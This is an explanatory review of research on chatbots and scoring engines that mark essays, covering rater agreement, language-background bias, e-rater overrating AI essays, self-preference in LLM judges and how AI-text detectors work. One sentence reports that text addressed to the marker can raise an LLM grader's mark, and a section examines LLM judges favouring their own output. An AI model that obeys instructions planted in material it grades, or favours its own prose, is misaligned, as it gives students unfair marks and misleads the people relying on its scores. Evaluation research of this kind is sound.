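Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, looked for differences between groups in the marks an open model gave to 12,100 real TOEFL essays. He had fine-tuned the model on 480 marked essays, which makes it closer to a scoring engine than to a chatbot marker. Among essays that ETS had placed in the same band (low, medium or high), the model gave higher marks to those by speakers of European languages than to those by speakers of East Asian languages.

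Some of this gap may be real. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data doesn't include the exact human marks. ETS put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers', so German speakers' medium essays may well be nearer the top of the medium band.

### Overall marks and marks for each criterion

Many teachers want a separate mark for each criterion because it shows the student what to work on. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared this kind of marking with single overall marks, using five open-weight models. They tested the models on about 24,700 ASAP 2.0 essays with one overall mark each, and on two collections of essays by learners of English with marks for several criteria.

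The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on the overall marks. On the collection with six criteria, its best average was 0.32. It did reasonably well on cohesion (0.57), the criterion closest to the quality of the argument, and worst on grammar (0.20), mostly because it was too severe. It marked grammar more than a full point lower than human raters did, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers suggest that human raters are more forgiving of mistakes as long as the meaning is clear.

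A teacher could detect this bias with little work, since for most combinations of model, criterion and prompt, comparing the model's marks with human marks on five of these essays was enough to reveal it.

The collections also differ in their writers and scales, so the study doesn't prove that separate marks are harder for a model than overall ones. Comparing prompts on the same essays avoids those differences. Giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric raised its QWK for overall marks from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered its average QWK on the six criteria from 0.32 to 0.24.

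### Public essay collections and real coursework

Chatbots agree closely with human markers in the best published results, but agreement varies widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that had appeared by August 2025. Their QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70, a common minimum for using automated marks in practice. Within a single study, values could range from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays.

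Li and colleagues had the impression from reading the studies that agreement tended to be higher on public collections than on classroom work, but they did not test this statistically.

The psychology assignments differ from the essays in public collections, which are mostly short exam essays on a handful of questions that need little specialist knowledge. The assignments covered 87 tasks, and marking them required knowing whether the psychology was correct. Only seven of the 65 studies used essays from subject courses like these, and 55 used language-learning tasks.

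Human marking also differs between public essay collections and university coursework. A testing company trains its raters on one rubric and settles their disagreements. University staff apply local standards, and if no one has written these down, they can't be included in a prompt. A model may also have been trained on a public collection and its marks, but not on unpublished coursework.

Finally, Li and colleagues found that some studies reported only their highest figure, while others reported an average or a full range. A researcher who tries 30 prompts on one collection of essays and publishes only the best result hasn't shown what result a teacher using one prompt will get.

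The models in these studies are old, mostly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and newer ones have not clearly closed the gap. The best of the 18 open models that Rangel and Davalos tested in 2026 reached 0.604 on ASAP 2.0, almost the same as the best result on Cambridge coursework, and one new release did worse than its predecessor. Commercial models looked better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, about the same as the 0.745 other researchers had reported for two human raters on ASAP 2.0. But the test used only 50 essays, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.59 to 0.85.

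Low agreement with human raters on these essays doesn't always mean that a model marks badly. Human marks in ASAP 2.0 correlate with length at 0.73, while the typical open model's marks correlate at only 0.42, the reverse of the usual complaint that scoring engines overvalue length. Rangel and Davalos used 100 marked essays to convert word counts into marks, and word count alone reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any of the open models. As with the 2012 prize essays, it's unclear whether the human raters were rewarding length or content. If they were rewarding length, a model that ignored it would judge the essays better but agree less with the raters.

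Combining the word count with the average mark from three models raised the figure to 0.758. This method requires local essays that have already been marked, so the chatbot becomes one part of a small scoring engine.

### School-leaving essays in Estonia

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used essays from Estonia's 2024 national trial exams, 781 by ninth-grade students and 764 by twelfth-grade students. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria, for a total of up to 27 points. The large language models marked one criterion at a time, with the official rubric in the prompt.

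| Grade | Model | Average bias | Average error | Within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9 | o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12 | Gemini 2 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

The researchers conclude that the models are about as accurate as human raters, with marks "always staying within the human score range". But their own figures show that even the best model was outside that range on almost a third of essays. The range is also generous. If one rater gives 1 and 3 on two criteria and the other gives 3 and 1, both totals are 4, but this method counts any total from 2 to 6 as within the range.

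The other comparison is biased against the models. It compares each model's error with each human rater's distance from the two raters' average score. Each rater's own score is part of that average, which reduces the distance. If all raters' errors are independent and equally large, a third human would be about 1.7 times as far from the average as the first two. Some models that look worse than the raters on a criterion might therefore match a new rater.

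The ninth-grade results are encouraging overall for a language with about 900,000 native speakers, but GPT-4.1 gave the twelfth-grade students nearly five points too many, and a stricter prompt reduced the excess only to 4.3. Karjus and colleagues also found that an essay can get a higher mark if it includes text addressed to the marker.

### The case for chatbot markers

Human marking has problems too. In Estonia's twelfth-grade exam, two raters mark each essay, and a third steps in when their marks are more than 30% apart. Karjus and colleagues report that 8.5% of essays needed a third rater in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher mark.

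Chatbots are more consistent in giving the same assignment a similar mark each time. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the marks hardly changed. However, they had set the models' randomness to its minimum, which a lecturer usually can't do in an ordinary chat window. Even then, up to 13% of assignments, depending on the model, changed degree class between attempts. A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by giving a First-class assignment 62 every time.

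Chatbots save money and time on marking. Rangel and Davalos estimate that marking 1,000 school essays costs between 12 cents and $7.20 with the open models whose usage they measured, and they cite a test in which a single prompt took 0.6 seconds per essay. The Estonian team spent about $20 on marking all the ninth-grade essays with GPT-4.1, even though it sent each essay to the model nine times. Checking the marks costs more than producing them, because a person has to read the essays.

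Many researchers propose using a chatbot as a second marker alongside a person. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, offer the best evidence for this. They had open models assess 631 answers by German university students in economics and medicine, then replaced one human rater at a time with a model. With the best pairing of model and prompt, agreement among the raters stayed the same or improved on 91 of 103 criteria.

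This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the agreement between human raters, used as the standard for comparison, was low. On whether an answer to one economics task reached a clear conclusion, their agreement was 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried at least 49 pairings on each task. With that many attempts on sets of 48 to 122 answers, a few pairings will do well by luck, and a department would have to choose its pairing before seeing the results. Most of the criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student had named a particular treatment, which are easier to check than the quality of an argument.

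Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared teams of human and AI markers. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two email replies in Chinese, which two human raters and seven older language models marked. The researchers estimated how consistently different teams would rank the students, where 1 is perfect consistency. The estimate was 0.81 for two human raters and 0.71 for two models. One person with two models was more consistent than three models. On the emails, however, adding a second model to a team of one person and one model made the ranking less consistent, because all markers counted equally and the person's share fell from a half to a third.

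Compression also causes a problem for second marking when a department averages the two marks. If the lecturer gives an essay 74, a First, and the chatbot gives it 62, the average is 68 and the student loses the First.

The department could instead keep the lecturer's mark unless the chatbot's differs by at least ten marks, and then ask another person to mark the essay. Most Firsts would need this extra marking because the chatbot puts them about 12 marks too low, so the department would lose much of the time saved. If a tired lecturer gave a 62 to an essay that deserved a 74, the chatbot would probably give it about 62 as well, so nobody would look at it again.

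## How essays written by chatbots are scored

ETS designed e-rater to score essays that exam candidates had written themselves. It applies the same formula when a student hands in a chatbot's essay, although clean prose is then no longer evidence that the student writes well.

Zhong and colleagues had ten language models each write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions. One asked whether governments should fund research with unclear consequences, and the other whether studying a society requires studying its major cities. Each model got the official question and a request for about 500 words. Professional GRE raters marked all 2,000 essays without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and e-rater marked the same essays.

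| Model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | +0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | +0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | +0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | +0.66 |
| Llama (first version) | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

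On this six-point scale, a 4 means a competent analysis and a 5 means a well-developed one. The human raters gave most of the essays at least a 4, but they gave only 6.5% of GPT-4o's essays a 6. E-rater gave 31.5% of GPT-4o's essays a 6 and the rest a 5.

ETS scales e-rater so that its average mark for candidates' essays matches a human rater's. The gaps therefore suggest that e-rater overmarks AI essays in particular, rather than all essays. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also published the e-rater and human marks for the 200 human-written essays they used as a baseline.

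The first Llama, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, is the extreme case. Its essays varied widely in length. Human raters gave 78% of them a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. They received these high scores even though Llama is an ordinary language model and, unlike BABEL, was not designed to fool the engine.

On the GRE, the human rater would reduce the effect of the engine's higher marks. Averaging the human and engine marks for GPT-4o's essays gives about 5.0, only a third of a mark above the human mark. For a typical essay by the first Llama, the two marks would be so far apart that a second person would have to mark it. If the test were marked only by an engine, that essay would receive a 4.

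### Why e-rater overrates them

The next table compares GPT-4o's essays with the 200 that candidates wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. For the first four features, a value closer to zero means fewer errors. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations of the human essays, calculated from the published standard errors. The figures for the error features are rough because their standard errors are rounded to one digit.

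| Feature | Human essays | GPT-4o | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.082 | −0.075 | +0.5 |
| Usage | −0.076 | −0.035 | +1.4 |
| Mechanics | −0.103 | −0.050 | +1.9 |
| Style | −0.333 | −0.328 | +0.2 |
| Organisation | 2.11 | 2.46 | +2.0 |
| Development | 4.29 | 3.79 | −2.7 |
| Letters per word | 5.11 | 5.90 | +3.7 |

GPT-4o made fewer errors in usage and mechanics than a typical candidate and used much longer words. A human reader might find such vocabulary heavy, but e-rater gives more credit for it, as it did with BABEL's essays.

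GPT-4o did clearly worse than the human writers on only one feature, development. Zhong and colleagues interpret the higher human scores as a sign of stronger structure and coherence, but the feature only measures the length of discourse units. GPT-4o's essays had about 12 units of 44 words each, compared with about 8 units of 73 words in the human essays. These figures imply roughly 520 words per essay for GPT-4o and 600 for the human writers, so length can't explain GPT-4o's high marks.

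Zhong and colleagues conclude that the engine's features work well enough for human writing but not for essays with almost faultless language and "shallow meanings". This fits the results, because chatbots make few language errors even when their arguments are weak.

The newest of these models date from May 2024. Better models might narrow the gap, because marks from humans could still rise while e-rater's are already near the top of the scale. The more recent tests below use other markers.

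### AI-written answers in university exams

Human markers can also give AI work higher marks than student work. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to five take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in summer 2023. Three required short answers within two and a half hours, and two required a 1,500-word essay within eight hours.

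The university created accounts for 33 fictitious students, and the researchers used them to submit 63 scripts, about 5% of the total. They removed reference lists and added some formatting, but otherwise left GPT-4's text unedited. The markers didn't know about the test, but they knew about ChatGPT, and the school had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true and for references that didn't support the claims.

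Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts for misconduct or poor academic practice, so 94% went unnoticed. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. All four flagged scripts were short answers, and markers flagged none of the 17 essays. With so few essays, markers who could spot 15% of them would still miss all 17 about one time in 16.

The unflagged AI scripts scored on average a little more than five marks out of 100 higher than the students' scripts, or just over half a degree class. Only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI script in the same exam. In the second-year essay exam, the 14 AI essays had a higher median than almost any 14 students chosen at random. In the final-year essay exam, the AI essays scored towards the bottom of the students' range, but there were only three of them, too few to show that final-year essays are harder for a chatbot.

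The real students could have used chatbots too, so Scarfe and colleagues didn't measure GPT-4's lead over unaided writing. Current models are also far better than GPT-4 and would probably score higher in the same exams.

### A Korean comparison by criterion

Unlike an overall mark, scores on separate criteria show which qualities earn AI essays their points. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports such scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

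The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points. Spelling and similar conventions accounted for 4.72 of those points and a suitably formal register for 3.47, together 44.7% of the gap. The AI essays received the maximum score in all 72 ratings for spelling conventions and in 70 of the 72 for register.

Without those two criteria, the AI essays would still have been about ten points ahead, so their lead wasn't only cosmetic. They led by 6.0 points out of 40 on content, 3.6 out of 10 on organisation and 8.7 out of 50 on expression. The rubric gives half its points to expression, while the official Korean framework it draws on gives less than a quarter, but a lower weight wouldn't have reversed the result.

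Students scored higher than the models on creative content (4.44 points against 0.56 to 2.78) and on natural Korean phrasing. The three readers agreed poorly on both criteria, so a school that wanted marks to reflect creativity would be relying on its least consistent judgements.

The study included only two student essays at each of three school levels, too few to support a general claim about students and chatbots. The readers also weren't properly blind, because they had helped write the rubric after learning the sources of an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. If a reader associated flawless spelling with chatbots, they couldn't compare student and chatbot essays independently, because they had also helped decide how many points spelling was worth.

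### Scorers trained on student essays

E-rater overrates AI essays, but some engines trained on human writing do not. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained seven scoring models on essays from the 2012 prize and a Cambridge English exam. They then used these models to score 3,023 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written on the same questions.

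The software's raw marks for ChatGPT's essays were mostly higher than the human marks for students' essays, but ChatGPT also tended to write more. After the researchers adjusted for length in the GPT-3.5 comparison, some models scored ChatGPT higher and others scored students higher. BERT, an early transformer fine-tuned on the marked essays, gave ChatGPT an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 and students 0.68. RoBERTa, a closely related model, also scored ChatGPT higher. XGBoost, which combined word lists with measures such as sentence length, gave ChatGPT about 0.65 and students 0.72. Older neural networks gave students an even larger lead.

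BERT and XGBoost had fairly similar records on student writing, but they gave conflicting results on whether AI essays were better or worse. Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT may be biased towards ChatGPT's essays because both models were trained on some of the same text, such as Wikipedia. BERT may instead be more accurate, since it agreed more closely with human raters on student essays. Nobody had marked the GPT essays by hand, so the study can't show which explanation is correct.

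### Do chatbot markers favour chatbot prose?

A higher mark for an AI essay isn't bias if the essay is better. To separate the two, a researcher needs blind human marks for both kinds of essay:

bias = (machine mark − human mark, for AI essays) − (machine mark − human mark, for student essays)

For e-rater and GPT-4o, the first difference is 0.65, and the second should be about zero because of how ETS scales the marks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies a similar correction to chatbots that judge answers. Comparing the raw marks a model gives its own answers and others' mixes favouritism with real differences in quality, so the paper's method first subtracts trusted judgements.

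A chatbot that marks essays may favour text written by the same model, a bias researchers call self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had voted for the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

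An unbiased judge could get a similar score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. They will choose GPT-4 in 82 pairs, 81 of them correctly, and the other model in 18 pairs, nine of them correctly. A perfect judge would therefore agree with voters in 99% of the pairs where they chose GPT-4 and 50% of the pairs where they chose the other model. The difference gives it a self-preference score of 0.49, although it has no bias. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4 in 88% of the pairs that included one of its answers, so much of the 0.520 could come from voters' mistakes.

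Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025) report results for actual essays in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* They had several models write essays on the questions Bevilacqua and colleagues used, then had models mark those essays and the students' own. The table gives average marks on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Marker | Students' essays | GPT-4's essays | GPT-4o's essays | Llama 3's essays | Qwen2.5's essays | DeepSeek-R1's essays |
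|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.536 | 0.702 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o | 0.472 | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.708 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
| Llama 3 | 0.520 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.702 | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.535 | 0.657 | 0.674 | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 0.614 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.597 |

In 24 of the 25 combinations, the model's essays got a higher average than the students'. The exception is Llama 3 marking Qwen2.5.

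*Skewed Score* (2025) recommends testing for self-preference with a second marker from another model family, and the scores in the table allow this test. GPT-4 scored its own essays 0.046 higher than Qwen2.5's, while Qwen2.5 scored its own 0.067 higher than GPT-4's. Across all ten pairs of models, self-preference averages only about 0.03, and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 pair accounts for nearly half of that. This is small compared with the average lead of AI essays over student essays, which is 0.15, so Dana would gain little by using the same chatbot as her teacher.

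That lead could reflect better essays, a general bias toward AI prose, or both. The AI essays probably were better to some extent, because the students were schoolchildren and learners of English. Park and Han cite a large study by Herbold and colleagues in which teachers also rated ChatGPT's essays above those of non-native students. But Oketch and colleagues had no human marks for the AI essays, so they couldn't measure any bias.

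### Predictable wording

Chatbot markers might favour AI prose in general because its wording is predictable. Zhong and colleagues found much lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, in AI essays than in human ones. If a chatbot gives higher marks for low perplexity, it will favour essays like Dana's whichever model wrote them, and probably polished ones like Paul's too.

Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. For most of these models, it made little difference whether the answer was their own. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave its top marks to article summaries that were more predictable than those the experts rated highest. Language models also gave summaries lower marks when the original article was less predictable,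 but the experts did not. This is better evidence of bias, because a summary shouldn't lose marks for the wording of the article.

Perplexity only partly explains which answers judge models prefer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge model compared answers in different languages, and its preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with differences in perplexity, which accounts for at most about 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the most predictable answers, where familiarity should no longer matter much. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, the models still scored 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming tasks, the bias was stronger when a model recognised its own work.

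None of these four studies used student essays. They make it plausible that a chatbot grading essays gives extra marks for fluent, familiar prose, but they don't show how many.

### What polishing does to an essay

To measure how a chatbot changes essays like Paul's, researchers need versions from before and after it worked on them. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about limiting car use and the US Electoral College, using three different prompts. GPT-5 then marked every version, giving up to 6 points for overall quality and up to 5 for each of the other criteria.

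| Version | Quality | Depth of argument | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's original | 2.69 | 2.13 | 2.64 |
| "Please improve" | 4.55 | 3.04 | 4.09 |
| Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | 4.23 | 3.36 | 3.99 |
| Rewrite freely | 4.74 | 3.05 | 4.15 |
| AI essay from the question alone | 4.34 | 3.37 | 4.11 |

A simple request to improve the essay raised its mark by nearly two points, to slightly above the average for essays the chatbot wrote from scratch. The true gain may be smaller, because GPT-5 was marking text from a closely related model and there were no human marks to check against. Of the three rewrites, the one with the deepest argument got the lowest overall mark, which suggests that argument carried little weight in GPT-5's marking.

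Scores for depth of argument rose by almost a full point even when the prompt didn't mention depth. A student who asks a chatbot to improve an essay may therefore get back a different argument as well as smoother sentences. Paul asked only for smoother prose, but his tutor would need to compare the two versions to know that the chatbot had left his argument unchanged.

Polishing also erased differences between students. Before the "please improve" rewrite, the most cohesive third of essays averaged 3.49 for cohesion and the least cohesive third averaged 2.09. Afterwards, they averaged 4.12 and 4.07. The new scores were less spread out overall, so even a perfect correlation between old and new cohesion would have left a gap of about 0.66 between the two groups. The actual gap of 0.05 implies a correlation below 0.1, so a teacher could learn almost nothing from the polished essay about how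 cohesive the student's own writing was.

The essays did not become more alike in every respect. The range of perspectives varied more between essays after each of the three rewrites, and depth of argument varied more when the prompt asked for a stronger argument. Overall marks were almost as spread out as before. But Inoshita and colleagues don't report whether the students who wrote the best originals still had the best essays afterwards, so the remaining spread may reflect chance variation in the chatbot's rewriting more than differences between the writers.

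Students who write informally or with non-native phrasing may gain the most from polishing alone, because it would spare them the penalty that Jadhav and colleagues found.

### Readers who suspect a chatbot

Some human readers give an essay a lower mark when they think a chatbot wrote it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme banned AI, but its staff did not use a detector. The researchers later ran one and counted an essay as AI-written if the detector classified it that way with high confidence. This category includes human drafts that a chatbot had rewritten.

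Applicants' essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. Yet after adjusting for about 400 characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. A typical AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, which lowered the chance by about 3.5 points in total.

Adjusting for essay quality as well raises the total penalty to about 6 points. This figure needs more caution because a language model scored the essays' quality. If that model overrates AI prose, the adjustment treats AI users as better writers than they were and exaggerates the penalty. The researchers weighted the scores to match ratings by five admissions officers, which should reduce the problem.

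In an experiment, those officers guessed whether essays were AI-written with an AUC of 0.70, well above chance but far from reliable. They gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and actual authorship. The officers may have been reacting to blandness that the quality scores didn't capture. But if suspicion itself lowered their ratings, applicants who wrote their own essays could also receive lower ratings for writing that sounds like a chatbot's.

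Scarfe and colleagues' markers seem to have had few suspicions in 2023, and they gave the AI scripts good marks. The GRE raters didn't know that some of the essays were written by AI. Blind human marks are therefore a good measure of how the text reads, but a wary tutor today might not give Dana the same mark.

### The three students' marks and ranks

Suppose blind human raters would give Alice, Paul and Dana a 5 each on the GRE's scale. E-rater would also give Alice about 5, since it matches human raters on average. If Dana used GPT-4o and her essay got the average bonus, she would get 5.65, which rounds to 6. Paul would probably score in between, because the chatbot removed his errors but didn't change his structure. A suspicious tutor marking the same three essays could reverse the order, putting Alice first and Dana last.

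When a teacher marks against a fixed standard, Dana's inflated mark doesn't change Alice's, but it can still hurt Alice if students compete for places. For example, Alice might rank 20th in a class of 100 where the top 20 win a scholarship. Ten students below her then submit chatbot answers that do as well as GPT-4's did at Reading, where the median AI script beat 84% of student scripts. Alice beat only 80% of her class, so at least five of the ten should overtake her. She would then rank 25th or lower and lose the scholarship.

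Karjus and colleagues warn against using AI essays' higher marks to compare the abilities of machines and students. Alice's problem is that the scholarship committee makes this comparison without knowing it.

### Retraining an engine on mixed essays

If an exam board retrains a scoring engine on recent coursework, some of the training essays will come from chatbots, and the engine will learn to score such essays as the human raters did.

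A hypothetical engine that uses only one feature, accuracy, shows how this could affect Alice. Student essays have an average accuracy of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and an average mark of 3.5. Among these essays, each extra standard deviation of accuracy goes with half a mark more. AI essays all have an accuracy of 2. Alice, a careful writer, has an accuracy of 1.

The exam board now retrains the engine on equal numbers of student and AI essays. In one version, raters mark blind and give the AI essays an average of 4.7. In another, they suspect a chatbot and mark those essays down to 3.5. An ordinary regression gives these results:

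| Training essays | Marks per standard deviation of accuracy | Alice's mark | AI essay's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students only | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Mixed, blind raters | 0.57 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Mixed, suspicious raters | 0.17 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Retraining the engine on scores from blind raters changes little, and it still gives higher marks to clean prose. If the scores come from suspicious raters, the retrained engine gives accuracy much less weight, and Alice loses half a mark on an essay she wrote herself. AI essays still outscore hers, because a formula that adds marks for accuracy can't also deduct marks for it when the essay is Dana's.

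A real engine has more features and could learn a more complicated rule, for example that essays with very long words and very few errors get a lower mark. That rule would mark down more AI essays, but also those of any student who writes that way. The exam board could avoid the problem by training only on essays from supervised exams. If it wants to use coursework, it first has to work out which essays came from a chatbot.

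## How AI-text detectors produce a flag

Turnitin and similar programs, which spread through universities in the late 1990s and early 2000s, look for copying by comparing a submission with web pages, academic publications and earlier student work. They highlight the passages that match, and a tutor can open the source next to the essay to see whether the student copied it. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that this method doesn't work for chatbot essays, because they are usually new text with no close match in any database.

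An AI-text detector estimates from the wording whether a language model produced the text. It has no source to show, so the tutor has nothing to check the estimate against. Turnitin now gives teachers both a Similarity score for matching text and a percentage for AI writing. It calculates them independently, so Dana's essay could score close to zero for similarity and 100% for AI writing.

A tutor could also ask a chatbot whether it wrote an essay. Hao, a researcher at ETS, warns that this is highly unreliable and produces many false positives and false negatives.

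### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model's probabilities predicted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the writer used:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose four tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their logarithms average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.8. If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the average would be −2.30 and the perplexity 10. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely tokens.

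Chatbots build sentences out of tokens to which they assign high probability, so their prose tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detector calculates a text's perplexity and flags the text if the result is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5, for example, it would flag a text with a perplexity of 4.

The companies behind most commercial chatbots don't let outsiders see all these probabilities, so researchers usually calculate perplexity with another model. Hao used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and so did Zhong and colleagues. Their figures measure how well GPT-2 predicts an essay's text, whichever model wrote it.

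Human writing can have low perplexity too. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which language models can predict well because it was in their training data. Plain or formulaic prose can also have low perplexity. When a student writes "there are advantages and disadvantages to both sides", a model will give most of the words high probabilities because thousands of other people have written the same phrase. English learners who stick to common words and safe sentence patterns may also write predictably.

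Turnitin's detector doesn't measure perplexity directly, but it had a related problem soon after launch. According to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, the company found more false positives in the first and last few sentences of documents, where students often write generic introductions and conclusions. It changed the software in May 2023 to reduce these false positives.

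Some detectors add a second measure called burstiness. In the original GPTZero, this was the variation in perplexity across a text, on the theory that people mix predictable and surprising sentences more than chatbots do. In a white paper, Turnitin (2024) uses the word for variation in features such as sentence length, so the two companies may not be measuring the same thing.

Researchers have also tried to correct for the subject of the text. An essay on medieval beekeeping contains many improbable words even if a chatbot wrote it, because the topic requires them. A detector called Binoculars uses two language models to estimate how improbable the words should be, then compares the text with that estimate. Another, DetectGPT, uses a model to replace some of the words and measures how much less probable the text becomes. A large drop suggests that the original wording was close to what a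 model would have produced.

These methods have worked poorly on text from newer chatbots. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 1,000 human essays and 1,000 written by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the human essays, Binoculars caught 42% of the AI essays and Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, caught 33%. On scientific abstracts, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.40, meaning it did worse than chance at telling an AI-written abstract from a human one. Adam and colleagues attribute the poor results to the old language models inside these detectors, which they say no longer predict what a current chatbot will write.

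Most of these researchers work for GPTZero, which matched or beat its competitors in almost every comparison. But they had more reason to discredit commercial rivals than free academic tools, and two of those rivals, Pangram and Originality, caught over 99% of the same essays.

### Classifiers that use measured features

A detector can combine many weak clues instead of relying on one number. It first measures features of the essay, such as its error rates or average word length. A classifier trained on essays labeled as human or AI then turns these measurements into a probability that the essay is AI-written. The detector flags the essay if that probability is above a threshold.

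Zhong and colleagues built classifiers of this kind for the GRE essays that human raters and e-rater had marked. For each of the ten language models, they built two classifiers using that model's 200 essays and the same 200 human essays from 2021. One used seven of e-rater's language features, and the other used 14 perplexity measures, including the perplexity of the whole essay and of its most and least predictable sentences. Both used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained each classifier on four fifths of the essays and tested it on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out.

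| Model that wrote the AI essays | Accuracy with language features | Accuracy with perplexity features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| Bard | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Koala | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Vicuna | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama (first version) | 94.8% | 99.7% |

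GPT-4o's essays earned high marks from e-rater for their clean grammar and long words. Those features also made the essays easy to detect, because a classifier can use the combination as evidence that a chatbot wrote the text.

The perplexity classifier did worst on Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, two of the newest models in the study. Based on its figures for Gemini, it missed 24 of the 200 AI essays and wrongly flagged about 12 of the 200 human ones. Zhong and colleagues also found that the newer models' essays had slightly higher perplexity than the older models', which would weaken this method over time.

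These results are good for an exam, where the questions are fixed and the testing company has plenty of human answers to train on, but they probably don't apply to coursework. The human essays came from candidates who had 30 minutes to type an answer, and they contained far more spelling and punctuation errors than the AI essays. If Alice spends a week on her essay and runs a spellchecker, hers will contain few errors too, and a classifier trained on timed essays could wrongly flag it as AI-written.

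The AI essays were also unusually uniform, because every model got the same short prompts and nobody edited the output. A student who gives the chatbot an outline, asks for a plainer style and rewrites a few paragraphs will hand in a less typical essay. Zhong and colleagues expect accuracy to fall on such essays, but they did not test any.

### Training on one model and testing on another

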